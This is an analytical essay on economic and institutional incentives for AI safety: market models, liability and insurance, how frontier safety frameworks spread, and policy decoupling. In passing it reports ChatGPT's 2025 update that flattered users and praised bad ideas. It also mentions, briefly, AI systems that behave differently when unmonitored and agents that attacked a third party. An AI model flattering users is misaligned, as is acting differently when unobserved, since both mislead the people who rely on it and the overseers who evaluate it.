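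In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada pay a passenger a few hundred dollars because its chatbot had wrongly told him that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The sum was small, but a company that handles thousands of such conversations a day will want to know how often its supplier's model makes things up. Hugging Face was a third party when OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026, so its losses gave OpenAI's customers no reason to demand a lower price.

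Leaked data falls somewhere in between. A business cares a lot about its own trade secrets, but it cares about its customers' personal data to the extent that customers or a regulator will discover a leak and blame the business.

### One provider and its competing customers

Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, works out how far the market goes in preventing harms that fall on the businesses using AI. The model has one provider of a language model and several competing firms that build it into their products, such as travel agencies with booking chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller unqualified legal advice, the agency suffers the loss of reputation or the fine, and the provider does not. They move in this order:

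1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for access.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to sell, and the market sets the prices.

Everyone measures safety training by the amount of data it uses. If the provider collects $n$ examples and firm $i$ adds $d_i$ of its own, each unit the firm sells costs it

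$$a + \frac{b}{(d_i + n^{\rho})^{\beta}}.$$

Here $a$ is the cost with a perfectly trained model, and $b$ scales the accident costs that training can remove. $\rho$ is below 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to any one product. At $\rho = 0.5$, 10,000 of the provider's examples count as much as 100 of the firm's. At $\beta = 1$, doubling the total halves the avoidable cost.

Safety training lowers a firm's cost per sale, so the firm sells more, and it takes some of those sales from its rivals. The firm counts them as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they are only a transfer. Each firm therefore trains beyond the point that would maximise the industry's total profit, much as competing brands overspend on advertising. With $m$ firms whose products have similarity $\gamma$ (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), a firm values a reduction in its own costs

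$$\frac{2 + \gamma(m-2)}{2 - \gamma}$$

times as much as the industry does. For five firms and $\gamma = 0.5$ this is 2.33.

The table below applies Tsoy's formulas with $\beta = 1$, for the case where the provider's own training is too small to replace the firms'. Safety levels are scaled so that 100 is the level two firms choose at $\gamma = 0.5$.

| Firms | Similarity | Level firms choose | Best for industry profit | Best for profit plus consumer benefit |
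|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 100 | 87 | 115 |
| 5 | 0.5 | 83 | 54 | 86 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 100 | 77 | 107 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 80 | 42 | 73 |

In every row, firms choose more safety than is best for the industry. But going from two firms to five lowers the level of safety by 17 to 20%, because each firm sells less and so gains less from a lower cost per sale. Firms choose more safety than is best for profits and consumers together only in the last row, where five firms sell very similar products.

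Even that last column leaves out any harm accidents do to consumers beyond the costs that firms bear. Tsoy adds this harm in an appendix and finds that it does not always justify more safety training. Safer products are cheaper to supply, so firms sell more of them. If training can prevent only a few accidents, the extra sales can do more harm than the training avoids.

### What the provider leaves to others

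The provider has a weaker incentive because it pays for its safety training before the bargaining starts and then has to share the benefit. With a flat subscription fee and half the bargaining power, it keeps 50 cents of every dollar its training is worth to the firms. At $\rho = 0.5$, it then collects only a quarter of the data that would maximise industry profit, if the firms would top up the training in either case. The firms would all be better off paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates alone and none wants to pay for the others.

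As long as the firms add their own safety work to the provider's, their products end up equally safe however much the provider does. But each firm repeats work the provider could have done once. The provider changes the final level of safety only when it does so much that the firms add nothing, which is more likely when it has many customers. It may then invest too little for the industry, because it keeps only part of the firms' benefit. It may also invest too much, because that benefit includes sales the firms expect to take from each other. With five firms, $\gamma = 0.5$ and half the bargaining power, the two effects multiply to about 1.17, which is above 1, so the provider slightly overinvests.

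Minimum standards work well in this model. A standard for the firms' products makes them safer only if it is above the level the firms would choose anyway, and the provider then does at least as much training as before. If the standard applies to the provider's model instead, firms cut back their own training, but never by enough to lower the total. A moderate standard of this kind can even raise industry profit by making the provider do the shared work. A very strict one can eliminate the profit from adopting AI, so that firms stop using it or the provider leaves the market. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement. Laufer and colleagues found in an earlier model with a single firm that weak standards can backfire.

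Tsoy excludes catastrophic risk and considers only smaller errors that decline predictably as training data grows. In Tsoy's model, safety costs money but takes no extra time, so a careful provider cannot lose a race. Adding rival providers would lower fees and leave safety roughly unchanged. The model therefore explains reasonably well why a bank's chatbot might become more reliable, but not whether the company that trained the underlying AI model will wait for a dangerous-capability test before releasing its next one.

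### The race to the top

Anthropic more ambitiously claims that one developer's visible safety work pushes its rivals to match it, which it calls a *race to the top*. Amodei has argued that a company has to stay competitive, and sometimes lead the industry, while managing the risks. If it succeeds, he says, it exerts a "gravitational pull" on the others. He counts regulation among the forces behind this pull.

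In the two-firm example, a leader could pull its rivals toward safety by showing that safety costs less than they had feared, which narrows the advantage of Fast. The leader could also give customers something to compare other products with, which raises $k$. Neither effect has to be large if the industry is already near the tipping share.

Customers do seem to make it profitable to fix some safety problems. After an update in April 2025, ChatGPT began flattering users and praising their bad ideas. Users complained loudly, Sam Altman promised fixes, and OpenAI withdrew the update within days. A competitor with a less sycophantic model would have had an obvious selling point.

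Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, used the episode to argue against relying on this mechanism in *Don't rely on a "race to the top"* (April 2025). He accepts that competition can push developers to be safer, but argues that this doesn't ensure that nobody acts unsafely, which is what matters for the most serious risks. He calls getting every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices the "adoption problem". Anthropic often cites its safety framework as an example that others followed, but Meta took 17 months longer to publish one. Adler wants minimum requirements for every developer alongside competition. He also tested ChatGPT again in May, after the supposed fix, and called the results "extremely weird", so even the quick response to an embarrassing and highly visible fault was incomplete.

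The objection is strong in a race like the one Armstrong and colleagues model, where only the winner's precautions matter. If nine of ten developers became much safer but the tenth won, their improvements would not help.

It is also hard to tell whether Anthropic caused the improvements that did occur. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published safety frameworks since September 2023, but notes that sixteen companies agreed to adopt them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Dubach's *Two Anthropics* (2026) points out that shared regulatory pressure could explain the resemblance between these frameworks as well as Anthropic's influence could.

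Safety rankings are also inconclusive evidence of a race to the top. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which grades developers on their safety practices, again put Anthropic first overall and in five of six areas. OpenAI had overtaken it in risk assessment by using a broader set of evaluations and more varied outside testing, as would be expected in a race to the top. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, while xAI fell from fourth to seventh. A company can drop in the ranking if its practices stay the same while others improve, so these changes are consistent with a general rise in standards. They also suggest that a low grade does not reliably make a developer catch up.

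### Do buyers choose on safety?

Anthropic sells largely to businesses and has grown quickly by doing so. Fortune profiled it as "the AI company for business", with a section headed "Safety leads to sales". Safety plausibly does help sales when it prevents harms that buyers notice. A firm that connects a model to its customer records wants the model to follow instructions, resist manipulation by outsiders and not leak confidential information. Some of the research behind those qualities also helps reduce larger risks.

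Anthropic's commercial success alone is weak evidence that buyers want more than this. Its models were also very good at writing software, and a customer who bought Claude for its code would have raised Anthropic's revenue just as much as one who admired its safety policy. Dubach thinks safety will most likely remain a competitive constraint, and therefore separates Anthropic's revenue prospects from its founding thesis.

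Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers in 2025 and found that they changed models mostly to get better performance. Only 11% had switched providers in the previous year, while 66% had upgraded models but stayed with the same provider. If few customers leave, the threat of leaving puts little pressure on developers. A large buyer can still negotiate over security and audits before it signs, and procurement probably has the most influence at that stage.

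There is better evidence that consumers react to companies' public stands. In February 2026, Anthropic refused to let the US military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's talks collapsing. Claude then rose to the top of Apple's US chart of free apps, and the analytics firm Sensor Tower estimated that Americans uninstalled ChatGPT almost four times as often on 28 February as on the day before.

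This hurt OpenAI, but it is weak evidence of how customers would react to a skipped safety test. The dispute was about how a government would use AI, it made front-page news, and users could switch from one free app to another in a minute. A stand on safety can also lose a developer business. The Trump administration, the customer at the centre of the dispute, ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products.

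Consumers can even reward a risky product. In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o, the model behind the flattery episode, with GPT-5. Enough users missed GPT-4o's warmth that the company quickly restored it for paying subscribers. Some of these users had good reasons to prefer it, though others may have been attached to the behaviour that worried safety researchers.

Buyers also have trouble distinguishing safety from advertising. At a Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) event, the host suggested to Amodei that a cynic would call Anthropic's mission marketing. An honest developer and a cynical one would give much the same answer. Customers mostly have to rely on the developer's own policy, which the developer can change. Anthropic's policy is voluntary, and in February 2026 the company announced a third version in *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy: Version 3.0* (Anthropic, 2026), after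 learning about what it called the policy's benefits and shortcomings. A customer who had chosen Claude because of the first version would have needed to read the third to know which commitments still applied.

### When users stop checking

Customers can punish a developer only for safety failures they find out about, and finding out takes effort. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) treats trust as a decision to check less often. In its model, users deal with a developer over ten rounds. The developer can make its AI system safe at an extra cost or leave it unsafe and risk a penalty. Some users always adopt the system without checking, and some never adopt it. Others check every time and stop using the system if it turns out to be unsafe. Two more types check every time at first and then only a quarter of the time, one after three safe rounds and the other after three unsafe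 ones.

In most of the calculations, using a safe system is worth 4 to the user, selling a system is worth 4 to the developer, and safety costs the developer 0.5. Using an unsafe system costs the user 0.8. With a penalty of 0.1 and a cost of $\epsilon$ for each check, the average payoffs per round are as follows.

| User | User's payoff, safe system | Developer's payoff, safe system | User's payoff, unsafe system | Developer's payoff, unsafe system |
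|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopts without checking | 4 | 3.5 | −0.8 | 3.9 |
| Checks every time | 4 − $\epsilon$ | 3.5 | −0.08 − $\epsilon$ | 0.39 |

An unsafe developer earns slightly more from users who never check, but loses nine-tenths of its business with those who do. If every user adopts at first, safety becomes more profitable once a little over 11% of them check. It is encouraging that a careful minority can protect everyone else.

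Each user in the minority who check has an incentive to stop, because once developers are safe, stopping saves $\epsilon$ and loses nothing. Even a user who relaxes only after three safe rounds more than halves the cost of checking. If enough users do this, the share who check falls below 11% and developers gain by switching to unsafe systems.

Bashir and colleagues ran simulations with the penalty set at 0.1. At a low checking cost, all developers soon became safe. At a cost of 0.5, the population cycled: users became less vigilant, developers cut corners on safety, users became vigilant again and developers improved. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed. When simulated users and developers learned from their own experience instead of copying others, safe development persisted at higher checking costs because some users kept trying vigilance.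 It still broke down at a cost of 2 in the main version.

An industry in which everyone adopts systems without checking them can stay safe only if the penalty for unsafe systems exceeds the cost of safety, which is 0.5 here. Otherwise, users eventually abandon unsafe systems that harm them, but they may keep using ones that are merely worse than safe systems. The industry can then settle into selling unsafe systems to everyone. That would be especially bad for third parties, since neither buyers nor sellers have a reason to stop.

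Real users already check fairly little. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, 66% of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. Those employees could at least have checked the output. An ordinary customer has no way to test whether an AI system would help someone make a weapon, or whether it behaves differently when it detects no monitoring, whereas in the model one check reveals the truth.

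Bashir and colleagues therefore recommend making checks cheaper through standard documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations. One competent published audit would save thousands of customers from doing their own, but it would affect sales only if it covered harms that customers care about.

### Firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause

Liability can give a developer a financial reason to avoid harming people who never buy anything from it. If courts reliably made firms pay for all the damage they caused, a profit-maximising firm would take every precaution that cost less than the harm it prevented. But a firm can't lose more than it has. Lawyers call a defendant *judgment-proof* if it lacks the assets to pay what it owes.

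Suppose a system has a 1% chance of causing $10 billion of harm, and a $50 million precaution would remove the risk. The precaution saves society $100 million in expectation, twice what it costs. But if the firm has only $2 billion in assets, it can lose at most that much, so the precaution saves it only $20 million in expectation. A firm that considers only its profits will skip the precaution. The precaution would pay for itself only if the firm had at least $5 billion in assets.

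Even a wealthy firm may skip a precaution if lawsuits against it are likely to fail. If victims had only a 40% chance of proving that the system caused their losses, a firm with $10 billion would expect the precaution to save it $40 million, and would skip it too. Proof could be a serious obstacle in AI cases because the harm may involve a developer, a company that adapted the model, and a criminal who used it.

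Anthropic was valued at $380 billion by 2026, according to Dubach, so a $10 billion judgment would hurt its owners without ruining them. That valuation is not cash, though, and would probably fall in the sort of event that led to such a judgment. The largest developers would be unable to pay full damages only after far larger disasters, which are the ones that many safety researchers worry about most. Smaller developers would be unable to pay after much smaller disasters, and people who run a freely downloadable model may have almost no assets to lose.

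Whom the court holds liable can matter a great deal. In an appendix, Tsoy finds that moving existing liability from downstream firms to the provider changes only the fees, because the provider passes the cost on. That assumes both can pay. If a start-up with $1 million in the bank causes $100 million of damage with a large provider's model, making the provider liable makes more money available to cover the damage. Tsoy also finds that new liability increases safety training where training prevents accidents. Where most accidents would happen despite training, new liability mainly makes the business less profitable and can reduce training.

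One remedy is to make firms pay for the risk of a disaster before it happens. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil proposed in 2024 that courts do this by awarding punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been catastrophic. Suppose the precaution in the example would also prevent a 10% chance of a $10 million accident. The firm would have to expect to pay about $300 million for that accident for the precaution to be worthwhile. US courts might well refuse to award that much, since the Supreme Court has said that punitive damages should rarely reach ten times the actual harm, and these would be 29 times the harm.

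Compulsory insurance is another. If the firm had to insure the full $10 billion, a fair premium would include $100 million for this risk, and the insurer could waive that amount for firms that took the precaution. The firm would then spend $50 million to save $100 million. Tan's proposal that developers put up collateral works in a similar way. Insurance has this effect only if the insurer can tell whether the firm took the precaution and has the $10 billion to pay a claim. If the policy covered only $2 billion, the discount would shrink to $20 million, and the precaution would again cost the firm more than it saved.

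### Courts and insurers in 2025 and 2026

In 2025, courts were only beginning to decide how ordinary liability law applies to AI. A mother had sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to one of the company's chatbot characters. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida let most of her lawsuit go ahead, including claims that treated the app as a defective product. In August 2025, the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his suicide and alleged that the company had rushed the safety testing of GPT-4o to beat a competitor. OpenAI introduced parental controls the following month.

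Character.AI and Google agreed to settle the Florida case and several similar ones in January 2026. A settlement compensates the family and gives other companies some idea of what such cases cost, but it produces no ruling on what precautions the law requires. The lawsuits still appeared to change products quickly. They also involved identifiable users whose chat records could be shown to a jury, and victims of a fraud or cyberattack that involved AI will often lack such evidence.

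The largest payment of the period was for copyright infringement. In September 2025, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Copyright law sets damages for each work, so the authors did not have to prove their individual losses. The case shows that liability can be large enough for even a frontier developer to notice when the law makes the harm easy to count, but few of the harms that worry safety researchers are easy to count.

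A new European product liability directive treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products sold from 9 December 2026. Injured people will have to show that the product was defective, but not that its maker was careless. The European Commission dropped a separate directive that would have made it easier to sue over AI when someone was at fault.

Insurers also moved in both directions, and some began to sell cover for AI failures. In 2025 the start-up Armilla and underwriters at Lloyd's of London launched a policy that pays when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which launched that July, audits AI agents against its own safety standard and offers insurance based on the result. Insurance is supposed to reward precautions in this way, but the customers are mostly businesses that want protection from an unreliable agent.

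Established insurers were more inclined to withdraw. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley had asked US regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims from some policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use its exclusions yet. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the US industry, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. Insurers can cope with a large loss at one client because they spread risk across many clients. They are more afraid of a fault in a widely used model that produces thousands of claims on the same day, because spreading risk then fails. A policy that excludes such an event gives the developer no discount for preventing it.

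## How do safety practices spread from one AI developer to another?

Twelve AI developers have published *frontier safety frameworks*, policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the safeguards they will apply if they find them. All twelve did so before any law required it. Pressure from customers and insurers doesn't explain this well, because the frameworks mostly address catastrophic risks that buyers don't notice in a product and insurers would rather not cover. The frameworks also resemble one another in structure and sometimes in wording, so the companies were probably responding to each other or to the same outside pressure.

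### Why organisations come to resemble each other

In *The Iron Cage Revisited* (1983), the sociologists DiMaggio and Powell asked why organisations in the same field are so similar. They argued that the pressure to conform now came less from market competition than from the state and the professions, and they described three routes to conformity.

*Coercion* is pressure from bodies that an organisation depends on, such as governments and powerful customers. A law is the clearest example, but a bank exerts much the same pressure when it buys only from suppliers with a security certificate.

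*Imitation* happens when an organisation doesn't know what works and copies one that seems successful or respected. For example, a developer deciding how capable a model may become before it needs extra security has no record of past disasters to consult, so a rival's published answer is an attractive starting point.

*Professional norms* spread as people train together, read the same work and change employers. Few people specialise in AI safety, and they move between a handful of companies. Several of Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI, and Jan Leike, who had co-led a safety team at OpenAI, joined Anthropic in 2024.

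In Han and colleagues' models, firms copy whatever pays best. In DiMaggio and Powell's account, firms also copy practices that make them look responsible, whether or not those practices are profitable or effective. The spread of a safety practice is therefore weak evidence that it reduces risk. Firms may also adopt a practice without following it.

All three routes can produce a dozen similar policies, but the timing and details should differ by route. Firms under government pressure would tend to adopt policies around deadlines and include what the government asked for. Firms that imitate a leader would follow it at varying intervals and might copy details that nobody had requested. If the policies spread through professional norms, they should resemble what shared advisers recommend.

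### Why similar industries can end differently

Some firms will adopt a practice alone, while others wait until enough other firms have adopted it. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) defines an actor's *threshold* as the number or proportion of others who must make a choice before that actor does, which is the point where the benefits of joining begin to outweigh the drawbacks.

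Suppose ten developers are deciding whether to publish a framework. Firm 1 will publish whatever the others do, firm 2 will publish once one other firm has, firm 3 once two have, and so on up to firm 10, which waits for all nine. Firm 1 publishes, so firm 2 does too. Firm 3 then follows, and the process continues until all ten have published.

If firm 2's threshold rises from one to two, firm 1 still publishes, but every other firm is waiting for at least two adopters, so adoption stops there. The average threshold rises only from 4.5 to 4.6. Someone who saw only the results might conclude that the first industry cared about safety and the second did not. Granovetter, whose own example was a riot in a crowd of 100, warned against inferring people's dispositions from such outcomes.

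Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the general condition for everyone to join. For every whole number $L$ from 0 to one less than the size of the group, more than $L$ members must have a threshold of $L$ or lower. The altered industry fails at $L = 1$, because only firm 1 has a threshold of one or lower. An industry fails at $L = 0$ if all ten firms would publish only after one other had. None of them would publish, even though their average threshold is far lower than that of the ten firms that all ended up publishing.

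The earlier tipping-share example gave every firm the same payoffs and therefore the same threshold, so several firms had to switch together at a loss. Developers with different customers, finances and beliefs can instead follow one at a time. A small outside push can also be enough to restart adoption. If a government or a large customer persuades any one of the nine holdouts in the stalled industry to publish, there will be two adopters. Both firms waiting for two adopters will then join, and the rest will follow.

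Real firms don't apply a threshold exactly, so Macy and Evtushenko let group members in their model sometimes join early or drop out. At the lower of their two main noise levels, a firm waiting for two adopters out of ten has about a 12% chance of publishing in any period when only one has. This noise made outcomes less sensitive to a single missing threshold. But the effect was much stronger in large groups, so an industry of ten or twenty developers would remain quite fragile.

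Adoption can also unravel. Suppose each of the original ten firms keeps its framework only while enough others keep theirs. Losing the first adopter is then much more dangerous than losing the last, even though both leave nine firms. If firm 10 withdraws, the others keep their frameworks. If firm 1 withdraws, firm 10 sees eight other adopters instead of the nine it needs and leaves. Firm 9 then sees seven instead of eight and leaves too, and so on until no frameworks remain.

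### From one framework to twelve

METR introduced the idea of a frontier safety framework in 2023. Anthropic published the first one that September, the Responsible Scaling Policy, which paired capability thresholds with required safeguards. For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, Anthropic would have to apply stronger protections. OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework in December. Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, a few days before an international AI summit in Seoul.

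At that summit, sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) listed their promises. Companies without a framework would publish one before the next summit, in France in early 2025. Each framework would set out the level at which a severe risk became intolerable and how the company would keep risks below it. If safeguards could not keep risks below that level, the companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all". Four more companies signed later.

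At least seven of the twelve frameworks appeared in the first three months of 2025, since companies announced more than half of them that year (*International AI Safety Report 2025*, 2025) and METR had counted all twelve by March. The summit took place in Paris in February. An early version of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a list of published frameworks, shows eleven, with xAI's marked as a draft and NVIDIA's missing. xAI finalised its framework later.

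The number of developers with a framework then stopped rising, and Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, still found twelve in September 2026. The frameworks kept changing. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 to 3.4, and Zhu found four of Google DeepMind's and five of xAI's. Zhu found no second labelled version for five of the twelve companies, although every framework describes how the company will update it. Many later revisions weakened earlier commitments.

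### Who stayed out

All twelve adopters are among the twenty companies that signed the Seoul commitments. METR lists six of the other eight as having published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

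None of the three Chinese signatories (01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu) had published, though Zhipu's chief executive had praised the commitments at the summit. DeepSeek and Alibaba, two of China's best-known developers, neither signed nor published. Western governments probably had less influence over these companies than over American ones. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Mistral, a French company, also missed the deadline for a summit in Paris.

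Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and the Chinese companies also all release *open-weight* models, which anyone can download and run. The developer cannot withdraw such a model or monitor its use, and users can remove its safeguards. Many of the protections in a typical framework are therefore of little use to these companies after release. To take a dangerous-capability threshold seriously, they might have to stop releasing weights, which is a large part of how they compete. Meta, which also released open-weight models, did publish a framework, but only in early 2025.

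Naver, Cohere and G42 published safety frameworks even though they were not at the frontier, and METR has written an example framework for "pre-frontier" developers. Some of the holdouts might argue that their models were too weak to need a framework, but these examples weaken that argument.

### Which elements spread

METR compared the twelve frameworks in December 2025 and recorded which of nine common elements each one contained.

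| Element | Frameworks that include it | Companies whose frameworks lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 | none |
| Accountability, such as board or outside oversight | 12 | none |
| A process for updating the framework | 12 | none |
| Security against theft of the model | 11 | Naver |
| Capability thresholds | 9 | Cohere, Naver, NVIDIA |
| A schedule for testing | 9 | Cohere, NVIDIA, xAI |
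| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, NVIDIA |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |
| Tests that try to bring out a model's full capabilities | 7 | Cohere, Magic, Naver, NVIDIA, xAI |

The elements that every company adopted are the least demanding. Any developer can promise safeguards, oversight and future updates without giving up a release. A halting condition, when it applies, requires the developer to stop development. Testing for a model's full capabilities is also demanding, and it makes the model more likely to be found to cross a threshold. Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI promised in Seoul not to develop a model whose risks they could not control, but their frameworks contain no condition for halting development.

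Some late adopters (Meta, G42 and Microsoft) wrote frameworks that contain all nine elements, as did the early adopters Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The companies also broadly agree on which dangers to watch. Eleven frameworks cover chemical or biological weapons. Cohere's framework focuses on harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation and discriminatory outputs. About half of the frameworks cover AI that speeds up AI research.

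METR records only whether an element is present, so a vague promise counts as much as a precise one. xAI's framework counts as having thresholds, although xAI says only that it "may utilize" them. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks' content against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%.

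The gap was widest for governance, where the best available practices would earn 75% and the median company earned 20%. These practices should be among the easiest to copy, because other industries have used them for decades and they require no scientific breakthrough. Yet only Anthropic described in detail a role similar to an executive risk officer, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Developers competing to match the safest among them would probably borrow a published job description.

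Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may partly reflect the youth of the field, and the scoring involves judgement. No company scored above 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, which suggests that nobody yet had a good example to copy. However, this does not excuse low scores on governance.

### From voluntary practice to law

California turned the practice of publishing a framework into a legal duty with Senate Bill 53 (SB 53). Governor Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025, and most of it took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Wilson Sonsini's *California Enacts Major AI Safety Legislation for Frontier AI Developers* (2025), the duty applies to "large frontier developers". These are companies that train a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and, with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

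The bill explicitly builds on what companies were already doing. *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and compliance cases, reproduces a passage from the bill stating that the major developers had established frameworks as "an industry best practice". The passage adds that not all developers were reporting enough to protect the public.

Under SB 53, a large developer must describe in a framework how it assesses dangerous capabilities, and it must follow that framework, but it chooses its own thresholds. Stelling and colleagues report that a violation can cost up to $1 million, though it is legally unclear what counts as one. If the developer materially changes its framework, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

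In the European Union, the AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks. Developers can show that they comply by signing a Code of Practice, which requires them to give a framework to the EU's AI Office. The Code asks for more than most companies had offered voluntarily. For example, a framework's risk tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Meta refused to sign the Code, but Mistral signed and so must give the AI Office a framework even if it doesn't publish one. Counts of published frameworks may therefore miss some that only regulators see.

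Companies that already had a framework stood to lose little from a law that required one, and might gain if their rivals had to meet the same requirement. Anthropic backed SB 53 early. OpenAI and Meta gave it "soft support", according to the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency*, while industry lobby groups opposed it. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) records that Meta had lobbied in 2024 against an earlier California bill with stricter requirements. The companies seem to have preferred a duty to publish their own policies to rules about what those policies must achieve.

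A legal duty also protects against the unravelling in the ten-firm example. If firm 1 is a large developer under SB 53, it cannot simply withdraw its framework, so firm 10 still sees nine other firms with frameworks. However, firm 1 can rewrite its framework, and the others may then rewrite theirs to match.

### Imitation or a common response to governments?

The timing suggests that safety frameworks spread mainly because of governments. At the end of 2024, fifteen months after Anthropic published its framework, no more than five existed. At least seven more appeared within about three months, around the deadline that the companies had accepted in Seoul. If firms had simply been copying Anthropic, it is unlikely that so many would have finished at the same time. xAI published a draft, which also suggests that it was trying to meet a deadline.

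Adoption by imitation can also start slowly, speed up and stop. If imitation drove adoption, the companies still without a framework need more than twelve examples before they adopt one. The plateau since March 2025 therefore fits either explanation, but the cluster around the summit is harder to explain by imitation alone.

Every adopter had signed the commitments, but that may be partly because companies that already planned to publish a framework had the least to lose by signing. The overlap therefore doesn't clearly add to the evidence for government pressure. Eight signatories did not produce a full framework, which shows how little pressure the pledge put on them.

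The clearest evidence that developers imitated Anthropic would be a company that published a safety framework after seeing Anthropic's and before any government had asked for one, but there may be no such company. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023) encouraged frontier developers to publish their safety policies before a summit that November. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their frameworks after that request, and Anthropic's came out around the same time.

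The frameworks have similarities in wording that no summit text required, which gives more support to the idea that developers imitate one another. The Seoul commitments asked for thresholds but left companies to define them. Microsoft rates a model's capabilities as low, medium, high or critical, the same four levels as OpenAI's first framework. Amazon uses "Critical Capability Thresholds", which is very close to Google DeepMind's "Critical Capability Levels". Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft each have a threshold for weapons assistance that refers to people with a basic scientific or technical education.

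Professional norms could instead explain these resemblances. METR publishes example frameworks and offers to help developers write their own. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, has published a list of what a framework should contain. Two companies that took advice from the same specialists could end up with similar thresholds without either copying the other. The published texts don't show which explanation is right, though drafts and correspondence might.

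Most likely, specialists and a few early adopters shaped the framework, and governments then got most of the other companies to adopt it. This partly supports Anthropic's claim of a race to the top. Governments saw from its framework that they could ask for such a document, and the 2024 commitments extended the practice to companies that might never have adopted it on their own. Competition seems to have mattered much less, since rivals did not copy many of Anthropic's more demanding governance practices even after publishing their own frameworks.

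## When does adopting a safety policy stop at compliance?

An organisation can publish a safety framework without changing its practices. Sociologists call this gap between written policy and practice *decoupling*. John Meyer and Brian Rowan introduced the idea in 1977 and argued that such gaps are a normal response to outside pressure and can arise without anyone intending to deceive.

### Why organisations adopt structures that leave their work unchanged

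Outsiders often can't judge an organisation's work directly, so they look for the departments, job titles and procedures they expect a responsible organisation to have. Having these gives an organisation legitimacy, which helps it attract money and customers and stay on good terms with regulators. But following the procedures strictly may slow the work down or conflict with other goals. Managers can avoid the conflict by keeping the formal structure while letting staff work much as before.

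*Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (Ali, Christin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a school. A principal may announce a teaching policy but is rarely in the classroom to see whether teachers follow it. Even when teachers do follow it, the school may play down the results that would show whether the policy helped. Everyone can sincerely believe in the policy because nobody collects the information that would contradict it.

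Patricia Bromley and Walter Powell later distinguished gaps between policy and practice from gaps between means and ends. A developer that promises to test its models before staff use them, but tests them afterwards, has a policy-practice gap. If it runs every test it promised but the tests cannot detect the danger, it has a means-ends gap. Bromley and Powell expect means-ends gaps to be more common when results are hard to measure and when outsiders demand transparency, because breaking a public promise then looks like a moral failure. Both conditions hold for AI safety. A compliance-only developer may therefore keep every promise that anyone can check and still leave much of the danger in place.

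### How rewarding one kind of safety work can reduce another

The economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom published the standard model of this problem in 1991. In their *multitask* model, an employee has several tasks but the employer can measure only some of them. If a school pays teachers for their pupils' test scores, for example, teachers may neglect whatever the test leaves out.

Suppose a developer does an amount $m$ of measured safety work, such as running a standard set of tests, and an amount $u$ of unmeasured work, such as looking for dangers that nobody has listed yet. Each unit of measured work earns it $b$. Each unit of unmeasured work earns it 1, because the work prevents some accidents and keeps good engineers from leaving. The total reward is $bm + u$, and the total cost is

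$$\frac{m^2}{2} + \frac{u^2}{2} + \frac{mu}{2}.$$

The last term is there because both kinds of work need the same engineers and computing power, so doing more of one makes the other more expensive. The developer adds each kind of work until another unit would cost as much as it earns:

$$m + \frac{u}{2} = b \qquad \text{and} \qquad u + \frac{m}{2} = 1.$$

For $b$ between 0.5 and 2, the solution is $m = (4b - 2)/3$ and $u = (4 - 2b)/3$.

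| Reward for measured work ($b$) | Measured work | Unmeasured work | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

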